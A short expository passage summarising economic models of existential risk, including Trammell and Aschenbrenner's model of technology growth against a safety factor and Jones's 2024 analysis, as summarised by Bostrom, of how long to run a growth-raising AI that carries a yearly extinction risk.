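Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the yearly danger is a technology level multiplied by a safety factor that improves at a fixed pace, (1 + t)^(−2). If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, humanity has a 14% chance of surviving indefinitely. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the danger adds up without limit and the chance is zero. Speeding up technology without speeding up safety can therefore be fatal, even though speeding up both would be harmless or beneficial. They also expect richer societies to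 spend more on safety, which makes faster growth more likely to help in their model of transition risk.

Jones studied a related choice in 2024. In Bostrom's summary, a planner decides how long to run an AI that raises economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. People who are already rich gain little from becoming richer, so they should stop early. But if the AI also lowers death rates, the total risk worth accepting is much greater. As in Bostrom's model, the main justification for a dangerous launch is the prospect of a much longer life, so someone who doubts that superintelligence would provide it should accept far less risk.
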